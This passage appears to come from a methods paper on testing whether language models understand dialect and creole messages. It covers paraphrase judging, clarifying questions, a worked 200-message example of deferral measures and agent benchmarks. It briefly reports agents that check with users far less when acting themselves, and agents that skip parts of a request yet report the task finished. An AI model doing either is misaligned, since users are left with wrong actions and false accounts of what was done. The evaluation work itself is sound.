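| Method | A misreading may pass as understood if | An understood message may look misread if |
|---|---|---|
| The model paraphrases the message | The paraphrase repeats the doubtful words | The judge does not know the dialect |
| The model fails, then succeeds once it has the meaning | It acts correctly the first time by luck | It fails the first time for another reason |
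| The model chooses between actions | Both readings lead to the same action | It picks the wrong tool |

"She has been married" is a poor paraphrase of "She BIN married" because it doesn't show whether the model interpreted the marriage as over. A follow-up question such as "Is she married now?" is more informative, but it should be asked in a separate conversation because it could hint at the problem.

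Automatic judges of paraphrases can be too strict or too lenient. In the Bengali study, a human gave full marks to a translation that used a different spelling of the Noakhali word for "one", while two language models gave it 7 and 6 out of 10. In the Mainz study by Bui and colleagues, the judge was, if anything, slightly lenient. A human check therefore needs to cover both accepted and rejected answers.

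Kang and colleagues supplied the meaning for Swahili and other languages, and the matched standard message makes this method easy to apply to a dialect. Testers should report how many items the model fails in both versions rather than silently dropping them.

Lucky guesses can hide many misunderstandings when there are few possible actions. If a model misunderstands 60 requests and guesses between two actions each time, it will choose the right one about half the time, so only about 30 misunderstandings will show up. Open requests reduce the number of lucky guesses. The model's chosen action seems the best main measure of understanding, because it is what affects the user. Paraphrases can serve as a check, and native speakers can decide cases where the action and the paraphrase conflict.

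### A reply to the model's question

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) observes that earlier tests of clarification mostly checked whether a model noticed an ambiguity and asked a plausible question. But in the reference games of Ali and colleagues, replies to clarifying questions did not improve one model's accuracy. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck. The test therefore has to continue for at least one more turn, to check whether the model uses the reply to answer correctly.

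Every model should get the same replies to its clarifying questions. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding assistants, scripts these replies in advance. If a task doesn't specify the sorting order and the assistant asks about it, the scripted reply is "Sort it descending". In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, GPT-4o plays the user and gives the prepared reply only if the question matches what is missing, so that a vague question doesn't get a helpful answer.

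Native speakers of a dialect or creole could write several replies to each test item in that variety: one that confirms or corrects the model's stated interpretation, one that explains a word, and one that rewords the item in case the model only asks them to rephrase. Researchers could then repeat the test with replies in the standard variety. If only the standard-variety replies help, the model works for these speakers only when they switch to the standard variety.

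Some existing tests, such as the one in *When and What to Ask* (2026), require an answer on the last turn. This keeps conversations from continuing indefinitely, but it forces a model that is still unsure to guess. A test of deferral should let the model decline or call a translator instead. It should also count the model's questions, because clarification can lead to long and frustrating conversations, as *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) points out.

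### An example with 200 items

Suppose an assistant gets 200 messages in a dialect and the same 200 in the standard variety. For simplicity, assume it answers correctly whenever it understands a message and wrongly whenever it does not.

| | Dialect | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and answered | 120 | 180 |
| Understood and deferred | 20 | 8 |
| Misunderstood and answered | 45 | 9 |
| Misunderstood and deferred | 15 | 3 |

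The assistant misunderstands 60 dialect messages and 12 standard ones, and it answers 75% of the misunderstood messages in each group anyway. Dialect speakers therefore get 45 unnoticed misunderstandings and standard speakers get 9, a difference that other measures show but this percentage does not.

| Measure | Dialect | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (messages answered) | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Errors among answered messages | 27.3% | 4.8% |
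| Needless deferrals among understood messages | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| Unnoticed misunderstandings among all messages | 22.5% | 4.5% |

With the earlier penalty of 4 for a mistake and a score of 0 for deferring, the total is +144 for the standard messages and −60 for the dialect ones. Always deferring on the dialect messages would score higher, at 0.

No single measure is enough. An assistant could avoid all unnoticed misunderstandings by always deferring, but it would then defer needlessly on every message it understood. If it never deferred, it would have no needless deferrals but 60 unnoticed misunderstandings in the dialect.

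A test should report the success rate after a question separately for messages the assistant had misunderstood and messages it had understood. Suppose that all 35 dialect deferrals were questions, and that after the reply the assistant acted correctly on 9 of the 15 messages it had misunderstood and 18 of the 20 it had understood. The combined success rate is 77%, but the questions corrected only 60% of the misunderstandings, and the assistant acted incorrectly on two messages it had already understood.

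The detection rate, meaning the share of misunderstandings on which the assistant deferred, is 25% in both the dialect and the standard variety, but the test is so small that the true rates could easily be far apart. In the dialect, the assistant deferred on 15 of 60 misunderstandings, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 36%. The standard variety has only 12 misunderstandings, so its interval is wider, from roughly 9% to 53%.

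Narrowing the dialect interval to 5 points either way would take about 290 misunderstandings, or nearly 1,000 dialect messages at the rate in this example. Including more of the difficult forms would reduce the number of messages needed, but the researchers would then have to weight the results to estimate how the assistant does in ordinary use.

The share of all messages that the assistant misunderstands without noticing is easier to measure. The two varieties differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points even if the analysis ignores the pairing. Because the items are matched, researchers can also follow Lin and colleagues in using McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two results differ. The test can't compare detection rates this way, because the assistant will often misunderstand different items in the two varieties.

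These margins assume that the items are independent. If many of them use stressed *BIN*, a model that doesn't know that form will get them all wrong, so 60 misunderstandings may come from only a few gaps in its knowledge. De Timmerman and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole conversation segments instead of individual judgments. A deferral test could resample by speaker and by dialect form.

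### Measures for agents

When an assistant can act, when it asks a question matters as much as whether it asks. Asking where Sue is after the courier has left is too late. The test should therefore record every action in order and report how often the assistant asked before the first irreversible step, separately for messages it understood and those it misunderstood.

The agent must have tools during the test. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short English scenarios about files, purchases, messages and similar tasks. The models often chose to consult the user when they judged a proposed action, but every model did so less often when it had to carry out the task itself. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A test that only asks a model whether it would check with a Jamaican Creole speaker could therefore greatly overestimate how often it would check in practice.

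Pochampally also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the user could undo the action, such as moving a file to the Trash versus deleting it permanently. Models went ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. A dialect test could present each message in four versions, combining standard or dialect wording with a reversible or irreversible action, to find out whether agents are as careful with dialect users as with standard users. Such pairs are hard to write without changing something else, as happened in 13 of Pochampally's 24 pairs on reversibility and the cost of mistakes.

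*DelegationBench* distinguishes asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. An agent that has misread a message and is certain Sue is at the grocery store will not ask where she is, but it might still ask "Shall I send the courier to the grocery store now?" That question lets the user catch a misreading the agent never suspected, whereas "Shall I go ahead?" does not. In the test, the scripted user should say no to a permission question that states the wrong action and yes to one that states no action.

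Scoring rules for ambiguous requests need some changes to fit dialects. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts it as a failure if an agent picks one interpretation of an ambiguous instruction without acknowledging the others. But a message in dialect may be clear to its speakers, and an agent that understands it should act on it. Combined scores can also hide a failure to tell the user about the ambiguity. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) gives 40% of its score on ambiguous goals for changing nothing before the ambiguity is resolved, and 25% for asking or safely deferring. An agent that explored within its permissions, changed nothing and never told the user could still get 75%.

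Leaving out an action can also be a misunderstanding. When Chen and colleagues made requests more indirect or formal, the agents they tested mostly left out required actions rather than taking unsupported ones. If an agent skips part of a dialect request and reports that it is finished, the test should count that as an unnoticed misunderstanding, not as caution.
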